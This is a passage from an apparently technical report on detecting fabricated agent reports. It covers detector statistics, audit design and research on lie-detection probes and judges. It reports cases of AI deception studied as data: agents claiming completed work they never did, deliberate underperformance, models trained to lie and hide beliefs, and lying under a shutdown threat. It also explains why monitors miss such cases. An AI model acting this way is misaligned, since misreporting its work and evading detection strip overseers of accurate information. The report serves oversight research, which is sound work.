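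Even a detector that checks claims against a log can raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Basu reports a 91% detection rate and a 4% false-positive rate for the receipt checker. At those rates, 98% of its flags would be correct on NyayaVerifyBench, but only 19% would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

Using two detectors in sequence helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a log checker with Basu's error rates checks only the runs that a text classifier with Advani's error rates has flagged. If their errors were independent, the multipliers of 13 and 23 would give a combined multiplier of about 300. Precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 1.3% to 23%, with a recall of 66%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a confusingly worded report can cause errors in both.

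### Comparing detectors tested at different base rates

Advani compares his detector with the best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When each flags 10% of its runs, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. But the judge's recall and precision imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of those runs could find only about 22% of the false successes.

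The judge's precision (58%) is higher than the detector's (50%) for the same reason. The judge's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7.6%, so its precision would be about 11% at the detector's base rate of 7.0%. The detector is much better, with over five times the judge's recall and a lower false-positive rate. Recall and false-positive rate allow this comparison because neither depends directly on the base rate.

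### Why AUROC does not show the problem

AUROC depends only on how fabricated runs rank against honest ones, not on how many there are of each. Adding a million more honest runs of the same kind would leave AUROC unchanged but sharply reduce precision.

AUROC also gives every honest run equal weight, whereas the performance of a monitor for rare events depends almost entirely on the few honest runs with the highest scores. Suppose one detector ranks 80% of fabrications above every honest run and the other 20% below every honest run. A second detector ranks every fabrication above 80% of honest runs and below the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. In 100,000 runs with 100 fabrications, the first detector finds 80 fabrications without a false alarm, while the second produces 19,980 false alarms before it finds its first fabrication.

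Recall at a stated low false-positive rate is a more useful test result. By the precision formula, half the flags are correct when the false-positive rate *f* equals *br* / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate and *r* is recall. With 72% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, *f* must be 0.07%, about one seventy-fifth of the false-positive rate of Advani's detector.

The detector's 72% recall probably comes from a test that shares tasks with the training data, and recall on new tasks would be lower. Advani gives recall and precision when the detector flags 5%, 10% and 20% of runs. Plotting recall against false-positive rate and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the detector's 0.94 on a random split than to its 0.83 on unseen tasks.

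### Label errors when positives are rare

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 runs and a base rate of 1%, and the labelling procedure wrongly marks 1% of honest runs as fabrications. The positives then include 1,000 real fabrications and 990 honest runs, so about half are false. In a balanced dataset, with the same procedure, only about 1% of the positives would be false.

These errors limit the scores a detector can reach. A perfect detector would flag the 1,000 real fabrications and none of the 990 mislabelled runs, so its measured recall would be 50%. Its measured AUROC would be about 0.75, because the mislabelled runs would score no higher than other honest runs. A classifier trained on these labels would also learn whatever caused the labeller's mistakes, such as a particular way of phrasing a report.

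Fabrications that labellers miss cause a different problem: they inflate the measured false-positive rate, especially for good detectors. If a labeller missed 27% of the 1,000 fabrications, roughly the share that Gurram's rule misses, 270 would be labelled honest. A detector with 72% recall and a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 99 honest runs and 194 of these hidden fabrications. All 293 would be counted as false alarms, giving a measured false-positive rate of 0.3%, three times the real one.

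Fixing the false positives in the labels takes little work, because the builder has to recheck only the 1,990 of the 100,000 runs that were labelled as fabrications. Fabrications that the labels miss are harder to find. Rechecking only the runs where the detector and label disagree removes errors that count against the detector but leaves those that count in its favour. The builder should therefore also recheck a random sample of the remaining runs.

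### Class weights and enriched training sets

A classifier trained on very few positives can achieve a low average error by calling almost everything honest. Class weights counter this by making mistakes on the rare class more costly. With *n* examples, of which *n*₁ are fabricated and *n*₀ honest, the usual balanced weights are:

*w*₁ = *n* / (2*n*₁) and *w*₀ = *n* / (2*n*₀)

Balanced weights give both classes the same total weight, and training minimises the sum of each example's error multiplied by its weight. Advani used balanced weights for his logistic regression. On his full data, a false success would have a weight of 7.1 and a true success 0.54, so one mistake on a false success would count as much as 13 on true ones.

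The builder can include a larger share of fabrications in the training set than occurs in use. This saves labelling effort, because a thousand additional honest runs usually improve a classifier less than a hundred additional fabrications do.

Both methods change what the scores mean. A classifier trained on a balanced set estimates the probability of fabrication in a population where half the runs are fabricated. To correct it, let *s* be the share of fabrications in the training set, *b* the base rate in use, *p* the classifier's output, and *p*′ the corrected probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fabrication are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the run. Replacing one base rate with the other gives a constant shift in the log-odds:

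ln[*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + ln[*b* / (1 − *b*)] − ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)]

With balanced training and a base rate of 1%, the shift is −ln 99, or about −4.6. An output of 0.90 becomes a probability of 8%, and an output of 0.99 becomes 50%. With balanced class weights, *s* is 0.5 whatever the actual mix, because the weights equalise the classes.

The correction makes the probabilities usable for decisions such as whether a flag is worth 11 minutes of a reviewer's time. It does not change the order of the runs, so it improves neither AUROC nor the trade-off between recall and false alarms. It also requires that the fabricated and honest runs in training each resemble their counterparts in use, apart from their proportions. Fabrications provoked by broken tools, for example, may not meet this condition.

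The builder can check the corrected probabilities on a random sample of real runs. Among runs with a probability near 8%, about 8% should contain fabrications. If the probabilities are all too high or too low by the same amount in log-odds, the assumed base rate is probably wrong, and refitting the constant is enough. Other patterns of error mean the runs themselves differ from the training data.

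### Testing at the natural rate

A test set drawn at random from real runs lets a builder measure precision without assuming a base rate, but it requires a lot of labeling. At a base rate of 0.1%, the builder would have to label 100,000 runs to get about 100 fabrications, and even then a measured recall of 72% would be uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points.

The builder can save work by estimating recall on a collection of known fabrications and the false-positive rate on a random sample of honest runs from actual use, then calculating precision for any base rate. The honest runs are easy to collect, but the recall estimate is accurate only to the extent that the collected fabrications resemble those that occur in use.

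### Audits that include unflagged runs

Once a detector is running, reviewers can estimate its errors by checking a sample of its verdicts against the log. They should sample flagged and unflagged runs at different rates, because fabrications are concentrated among the flagged ones. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each checked run as 1/*p* runs, where *p* is the probability that the reviewers selected it.

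Suppose a detector flags 6,000 of 100,000 runs. An auditor checks 10% of the flagged runs (600) and finds 72 fabrications, then checks 2% of the unflagged runs (1,880) and finds 6.

| Group | Runs | Checked | Fabrications found | Weight | Estimated fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 600 | 72 | 10 | 720 |
| Unflagged | 94,000 | 1,880 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,480 | 78 | | 1,020 |

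The estimated base rate is 1.02%, precision is 12%, and recall is 71% (720 / 1,020). Without the weights, the estimated base rate would be 3.1% (78 fabrications in 2,480 checks).

Most of the uncertainty comes from the six fabrications in the unflagged group, each of which represents 50 runs. The 95% interval for that count is about 2 to 13, so recall could be between roughly 52% and 87%. Grouping the unflagged runs by score and checking more of those just below the threshold would usually narrow the interval. Runs with low scores still need some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for fabrications that the auditor could never select.

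For a fixed number of checks, the most precise estimate of the total comes from sampling each group in proportion to *N*√[*q*(1 − *q*)], where *N* is its size and *q* its expected share of fabrications. In this example, about 27% of the checks should go to flagged runs and 73% to unflagged ones. The unflagged runs get more checks, even though nearly all of them are honest, because the group is so large that a small error in its estimated fabrication rate changes the total considerably.

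Auditors who checked only the flagged runs in the example would learn the precision but would not find the 300 missed fabrications. If they treated every unflagged run as honest, they would calculate a recall of 100% and a base rate of 0.72%. A new detector trained on these labels would learn to treat the 300 missed fabrications as honest, and the next audit of flagged runs would not reveal this error.

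### Estimating the base rate from the flags

If a detector's error rates are known, its share of flagged runs can be converted into a base rate without further checking. Let *q* now be that share. It consists of correct and false flags, so *q* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Solving for *b* gives the formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With Advani's recall of 72% and false-positive rate of 5.38%, a flag rate of 6.05% gives a base rate of 1.0%. At such low base rates, the result is extremely sensitive to the false-positive rate, *f*. If the true *f* were 5.0%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 1.6%, and if it were 6.1%, the formula would give a negative number. The correction is therefore of little use unless *f* is well below the base rate or known very precisely.

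It also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the new population. Gurram's data show how this assumption can fail. Among 734 runs without a tool call, the fabrication rule flagged 331 and the LLM judge flagged 437, not counting pure placeholders. If the judge is correct, the published precision implies a recall of 73% and a false-positive rate of about 4%.

Correcting a single model's count with these pooled rates gives too low a figure for Gemini-2.0-Flash and too high a figure for GPT-4o-mini. The rule flagged 77 of Gemini-2.0-Flash's 190 runs without a tool call. The correction raises this to about 101, but the judge found 131. For GPT-4o-mini, the rule flagged 29 of 120 and the correction raises this to about 35, but the judge found 29. The rule evidently misses more of Gemini's fabrications than of GPT-4o-mini's. A monitoring team should therefore re-estimate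 the error rates whenever the model changes, using an audit that includes unflagged runs.

### How many honest runs a test needs

A detector that flags none of 100 honest runs may still have a false-positive rate that is far too high to be useful when fabrications are rare. If the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent honest runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*. A detector that raises no false alarms in 3,000 honest runs therefore has a rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If it raises one false alarm, the same limit requires about 4,700 runs.

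The maximum false-positive rate a detector can have depends on the base rate of fabrications where it will be used. With 72% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, a builder needs about 4,200 honest runs without a false alarm to be confident that at least half of all flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.01%, the builder needs about 42,000. Basu's 600 clean scenarios would have been too few in either case, even if the checker had flagged none of them.

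These numbers are correct only if runs are independent. The 8,146 true successes in Advani's data come from at most 278 tasks, each attempted many times. A detector that wrongly flags one run of a task is likely to flag others, because they contain the same requests and similar replies. If all runs of a task got the same verdict, which is the extreme case, the data would amount to only 278 independent tests. A detector with no false alarms in those tests could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.1%, rather than the 0.04% limit calculated from the number of runs. Adding new tasks is therefore more useful than adding runs of the same ones.

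## Why detectors tested on synthetic lies may not transfer

Real fabrications are scarce, so researchers usually develop detectors on deliberately produced lies, mostly from conversations. These detectors often score very well on new lies of the same kind but much worse on other kinds. This matters for monitoring agents, because a false report about a tool call differs from most of the lies in the training sets.

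### Early success with linear probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trains activation probes on two simple datasets. One pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains replies to short role-play scenarios. The paper then tests the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on an insider tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation.

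The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the probe promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

The recall figure now looks less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and found that the released code did not match the described method. The method averages the scores of all tokens in a reply and sets the threshold on those averages, but the code set it on individual tokens pooled from all the replies. With the described method, recall on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so this error does not affect them.

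### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers a wider range of lies, including lies elicited by a prompt and lies that models were trained to tell. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and a classifier based on follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

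Labelling errors may explain some of those low scores. In one setting, a model answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is worded harmlessly. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer key on Llama 3.3 70B's samples. The second model disagreed with the key in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

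Another possible explanation for the failures was that the detectors had learned the wrong features from off-policy lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this by collecting lies that models wrote themselves. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example with a threat of shutdown or in a role that gave it a reason to lie. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 was given the correct answer and reviewed the case. The review changed about 25% of the labels. The full collection has about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

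Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. AUROC on the other half stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of lie types closed the gap between the two halves.

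On-policy data alone was therefore not enough to make the detectors transfer. It may still help, since the study reports no matched comparison with off-policy lies of the same types. The result also doesn't apply directly to activation probes, because the detectors were fine-tuned language models.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues examined lies that come from training instead of a prompt. They trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One is to choose French word endings as if the user were a woman, while denying knowledge of the user's gender. Another is to make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, and a third is to invent academic citations.

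A model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial. To show that their models held the hidden belief, Cooney and colleagues kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning stated it. They also gave some models new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming in 94%.

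The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged. Chance is 0.5. AUROC is in brackets.

| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Models trained to lie | Gender lie, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.68) |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.90–0.93) |
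| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) | 0.51 (0.65–0.70) |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained models. An LLM judge that could read the models' reasoning still reached 0.82, but the test favoured the judge because every lie in the selected runs came with reasoning that revealed the lie.

The last column shows a control in which Cooney and colleagues gave the gender instructions to an untrained model in a prompt. The instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier failed there too, so they failed because of the type of lie, not the training. Only the "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version and badly on the trained models. The control covers two of the seven behaviours, lies about female users and lies about male users, so the cause of the drop on the other five is less clear.

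Part of the drop also comes from the threshold. On the trained models, the instruction probe ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and it was evidently wrong for these conversations. Resetting it would recover some of the loss, but that requires labelled examples from the new setting.

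### What the detectors may have learned instead

A detector can score well by recognising the setting of the lies it was trained on. In one example printed by Hopkins and colleagues, the lying chess player's system prompt threatens deletion if it plays too well, while the honest player's prompt contains no such threat. In another, a star appears next to the wrong answer only in the lying version. If most of the data looks like this, a detector can learn to identify lies by cues such as the threat or the star.

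The transfer results fit this explanation. Detectors trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art did well on models that played chess badly on purpose, and both behaviors involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and training on other kinds of lies rarely helped detectors recognize deliberate underperformance.

Probes show the same weakness in a more extreme form. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors in the Aletheia's Quest contest. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, afterwards ran five of its linear probes on a collection of 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave lies significantly lower scores than honest answers on at least one other. The probes had learned a real signal, but its relation to lying reversed in a new setting. A probe that had learned nothing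 would perform at chance (0.5) on every dataset.

**Instructions to lie** are another cue. In the varied prompted lies of Cooney and colleagues, every lie follows a prompt that encourages lying and every honest answer follows one that encourages honesty, so a probe that detects only the instruction would score perfectly. In the prompted gender test, the same system prompt precedes both the lies about gender and the honest answers about other things, such as the user's age. A probe that detects only the instruction would score at chance there, and the instruction probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50. Its AUROC of 0.68 suggests it had learned a little more than to detect the instruction. Training it on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues did not help; its median balanced accuracy on the varied lies went from 0.84 to 0.81.

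A better training set would include both lies and honest answers given under the same instruction. EleutherAI trained one of its probes this way, using cases where a model was told to lie and either did so or told the truth anyway. But the group had little trust in that probe outside its training data, so its final detector used it only when a transcript contained tool calls and the judge found no factual claim to check.

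**Role-play** may not involve lying at all. A model that speaks as a company's press officer may represent its words as a character's lines, as a novelist does. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark in which it played a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. The model denied the breach but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a story would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on replies like these could learn to recognise fiction, whereas an agent reporting on a bug fix is not usually playing a character.

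**A prompt can also change what the model believes.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept this identity under questioning unless they presented strong evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. By contrast, it almost always dropped the MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. A method that labels a statement a lie when it contradicts a belief recorded in another conversation would label the Qwen claim a lie, although the model may have represented it as true at the time. A probe trained on such labels would then learn to detect a change of context.

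Finally, the model may have **no access to the truth** about what it is describing. For example, a star next to an option may influence a model's choice, while the model explains the choice by the content of the question. The process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model is then confabulating, meaning it produces a plausible reason without concealing anything. A detector that relies on the model's own knowledge could not catch this.

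The evidence for this last explanation is indirect. Models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "did you lie?", which is consistent with their lacking insight into their own choices. But Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that models could produce the same difference by staying in character when addressed directly. Confabulation is also less likely to explain a failure to detect a false claim such as "I ran the tests", because the agent's earlier tool calls are normally still in its input. It becomes more likely in long runs, where some harnesses replace the early part of the transcript with a summary.

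### Why the labels are uncertain

Several of these causes concern the training labels as much as the detectors. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog.

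Telling the two apart requires changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adjusts to what the other party believes. This is harder with a language model than with an animal. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. A model's goals are unclear, and its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt. Direct questions don't settle the matter either, since a model keeping up a lie would answer them falsely.

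Liars' Bench and Cooney and colleagues avoid part of the problem by targeting any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. But someone still has to establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, so scores on these sets probably overstate how well detectors would do on lies in general.

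A model's written reasoning is the clearest evidence of what it believes, and Smith and colleagues consider this evidence sound for current models. They also warn that labels based on it mark deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector could then score well by picking up whatever accompanies the deception that the reasoning does mention.

### What a log settles and what it leaves open

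These doubts don't apply to fabrication labels that come from a complete log, because those labels don't depend on what the model believed. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents for a related reason. An agent's actions can contradict its report, whereas in a pure conversation a model's words can contradict only its other words, and it isn't obvious which of them express its belief.

Even with accurate labels, a probe trained on lies can miss fabrications, because it detects, at best, a state in which the model represents its own statement as false. A misread test count or a routine closing sentence can be a fabrication even when the model is not in that state.

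The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that 60% of an agent's fabrications are lies. A probe that ranks every lie above every honest run, but can't distinguish the other fabrications from honest runs, has an AUROC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its recall can't exceed about 60% at a low false-positive rate. Nobody has measured the real share of lies.

Labels for lies can also conflict with labels for fabrications. Hopkins and colleagues told GPT-5 to prefer "not lie" when a claim is unsupported but no evidence contradicts it. Under that rule, the travel agent that said none of its three hotels served breakfast, when the search results didn't mention breakfast, would count as honest. A detector trained on such labels would learn to accept invented details unless they contradict a tool's output.

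### Evidence that transfer is possible

Large models can detect lies well without being trained on examples of them. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-235B separated lies from honest answers in the data of Hopkins and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma 3 27B. A prompted model has no training set of lies to overfit, so its errors can't be failures of transfer in the usual sense. Across the 31 models tested by Cooney and colleagues, detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with a rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. This trend was measured only on prompted lies.

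The 0.98 needs some caution because another language model, GPT-5, produced the labels. In a check of five to ten examples per lie type, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator between 60% and 100% of the time. Qwen's score therefore shows that it judges lies much as GPT-5 does, but not necessarily that it detects them accurately.

In these tests, prompted judges also know many of the same facts as the model they are judging, an advantage they would lose with agents. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and half of which it reliably got wrong. Every transcript had the same one-sentence reply saying that the assistant didn't know the answer, so the replies contained no information about which denials were lies. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could itself answer the question predicted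 the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

A judge may be able to check a claim about the capital of Honduras from general knowledge, but to check whether an agent ran a test suite, it has to find the call in the transcript and compare it with the claim. None of the five judges that Advani tested on customer-service agents scored above 0.65. This is consistent with that difference, although Advani's labels and shortened tool outputs may also have lowered the scores.

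Even in the contest, a simple judge's AUROC was about 0.96 on one validation set and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other. EleutherAI raised the lower score to between 0.86 and 0.92 by having the judge answer the question itself, then list the claims in the reply, then give a verdict. The group refined this procedure over many submissions scored on the same data, so the improved figures are probably somewhat too high.

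The most encouraging evidence for probes comes from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), an ICML workshop paper. A probe trained on role-play lies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on data from the test settings scored much higher, so the activations did contain the information, but the role-play probe was using the wrong part of them.

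Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. They asked a language model to describe what distinguished the examples at either end of each component and to rate whether that contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components, still trained only on role-play, scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance. When they instead chose components using labelled examples from the test settings, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

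A probe trained on one kind of lie can therefore work on another if someone selects the right components. In tests with one small model and one training set, the selection method worked well on one target but only slightly on the other. The method also can't add missing information, so it doesn't help detect fabrications that the model doesn't represent as false.

### Tests on agents' own reports

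Most of this evidence concerns trivia, personas and questions about a model's hidden traits. The insider-trading scenario is closer to agent fabrication because the model reports on something it did, but the situation is mostly scripted. A few studies from 2026 test detectors directly on agents' reports.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure in 477 variants of AppWorld tasks, with threats, sponsored options, broken tools or limited quotas. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each report with the execution record and labelled explicit contradictions as "falsification". This category is close to this report's definition of fabrication, although a language model made the comparison.

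They then fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a falsification probe on its activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifications at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If 1% of runs contained a falsification, about one flag in six would be correct at the lower false-positive rate.

This probe never receives the activations of the agent that wrote the report, so it can't be detecting that agent's internal representation of a lie. It is more like a text classifier that uses GLM's reading of the transcript, including the tool outputs that contradict the report. It therefore doesn't depend on the agent having represented its fabrications as false. But the probe may also be using writing style to identify which model wrote the report. Style is a clue to the label because Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more falsifications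 than any other model, while Claude Opus 5 had no reports labelled deceptive.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the agents' own activations. Their dataset has 3,210 runs by three open models, including 940 in which the agent reported completing a task it had not completed as asked. The probe combines activations from the first step, the most recent steps, and the point just before the agent writes its final report. On average, its AUROC was 0.086 higher than that of the best LLM judge, and Xu and colleagues report that it also works on task types absent from its training data.

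Every false report in this dataset comes from a task made impossible by a missing file or an unavailable source, while many honest runs come from tasks with working tools. The probe could therefore get part of its score by detecting the obstacle rather than the false report. The prompt is another clue, since some prompts encourage the agent not to give up and others ask it to report limitations. Computing the score only on impossible tasks, separately for each prompt, would remove both clues.

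Two other papers suggest that activations contain useful information before an agent reports anything. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) examines agents that guess or fabricate files to make a task look finished. It reports that shifting the activations in an "honest" direction turned 56.0% of selected deceptive runs into honest ones, so the direction has some influence on the agent's behaviour. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on a model's middle layers recognised types of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. But an incorrect call is different from a false report, because an agent may describe the call accurately.

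All four studies train their probes on agent runs. Their results make it more plausible that a detector for fabrications can work, but none of the studies tests whether a detector trained on conversational lies would catch agent fabrications.

### A test that would measure transfer

A direct test of transfer needs one model, several training sets and a single test set. The training sets could be conversational lies, agent reports written under an instruction to fabricate, and agent reports written after a tool failed. The test set would contain fabrications that the same model produces in ordinary agent tasks without being told to, labeled using complete logs. It should also contain honest runs from the same tasks, including honest failures.

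1. Train one detector on each training set. Choose its layer, its settings and the number of training steps without using any target data.
2. Set one threshold on ordinary chat and another on a separate sample of honest agent runs, in each case allowing 1% false positives.
3. Score the target runs, and report AUROC as well as recall and the actual false-positive rate at both thresholds.
4. Train a detector of the same type on part of the target data and test it on tasks it has not encountered. This gives the score that was achievable.
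5. Score the same runs with baselines that need no training on lies, such as a prompted judge, the length of the run and the probability of the report's words.

If the AUROC is good and recall is poor only at the chat threshold, the builder needs to change only the threshold. A poor AUROC means the detector has learned the wrong signal.

Let *A*₀ be the AUROC of the best baseline, *A*₁ that of the transferred detector, and *A*₂ that of the detector trained on the target. The share of the possible improvement that transfers is:

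transfer = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*A*₂ − *A*₀)

For example, scores of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.93 give a transfer of 0.07 / 0.28, or 25%. The measure is meaningful only if *A*₂ is clearly above *A*₀. Otherwise, even training on the target gives no clear advantage, so there is no gain to measure transfer against.

A few further comparisons would help separate the causes of a low score.

| Test the same detector on | A large drop from the first to the second suggests |
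|---|---|
| Instructed lies in conversation, then instructed fabrications by an agent | It relied on features of conversation |
| Instructed fabrications, then uninstructed ones | It detected the instruction |
| Fabrications by an agent with a persona, then by one without | It detected role-play |
| Fabrications the agent contradicts when asked separately, then ones it repeats | It needs the model to represent the claim as false |

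For the last comparison, the builder copies each run just before the final report and questions the copy, so that the answer can't influence the report. The answer is imperfect evidence of what the model represents, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give, but the builder uses it only to group the fabrications identified from the log.

The main difficulty is finding enough fabrications. With 100 fabrications and 100 honest runs, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so it can be distinguished from 0.95 but not from 0.70. Each threshold needs at least 1,000 honest runs, so that a 1% false-positive rate is based on about ten false positives rather than one. Builders can avoid most of the labelling work by covering only claims that code can check, such as whether the agent ran a test suite or opened a file.

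Researchers then have to repeat the whole test on other models. Activations differ between models, so each model needs its own probe, trained on the same training sets. A high transfer score on one model shows that the training sets worked for that model. Only high scores on several models would justify using the sets to train a probe for a model whose fabrications nobody has collected yet.
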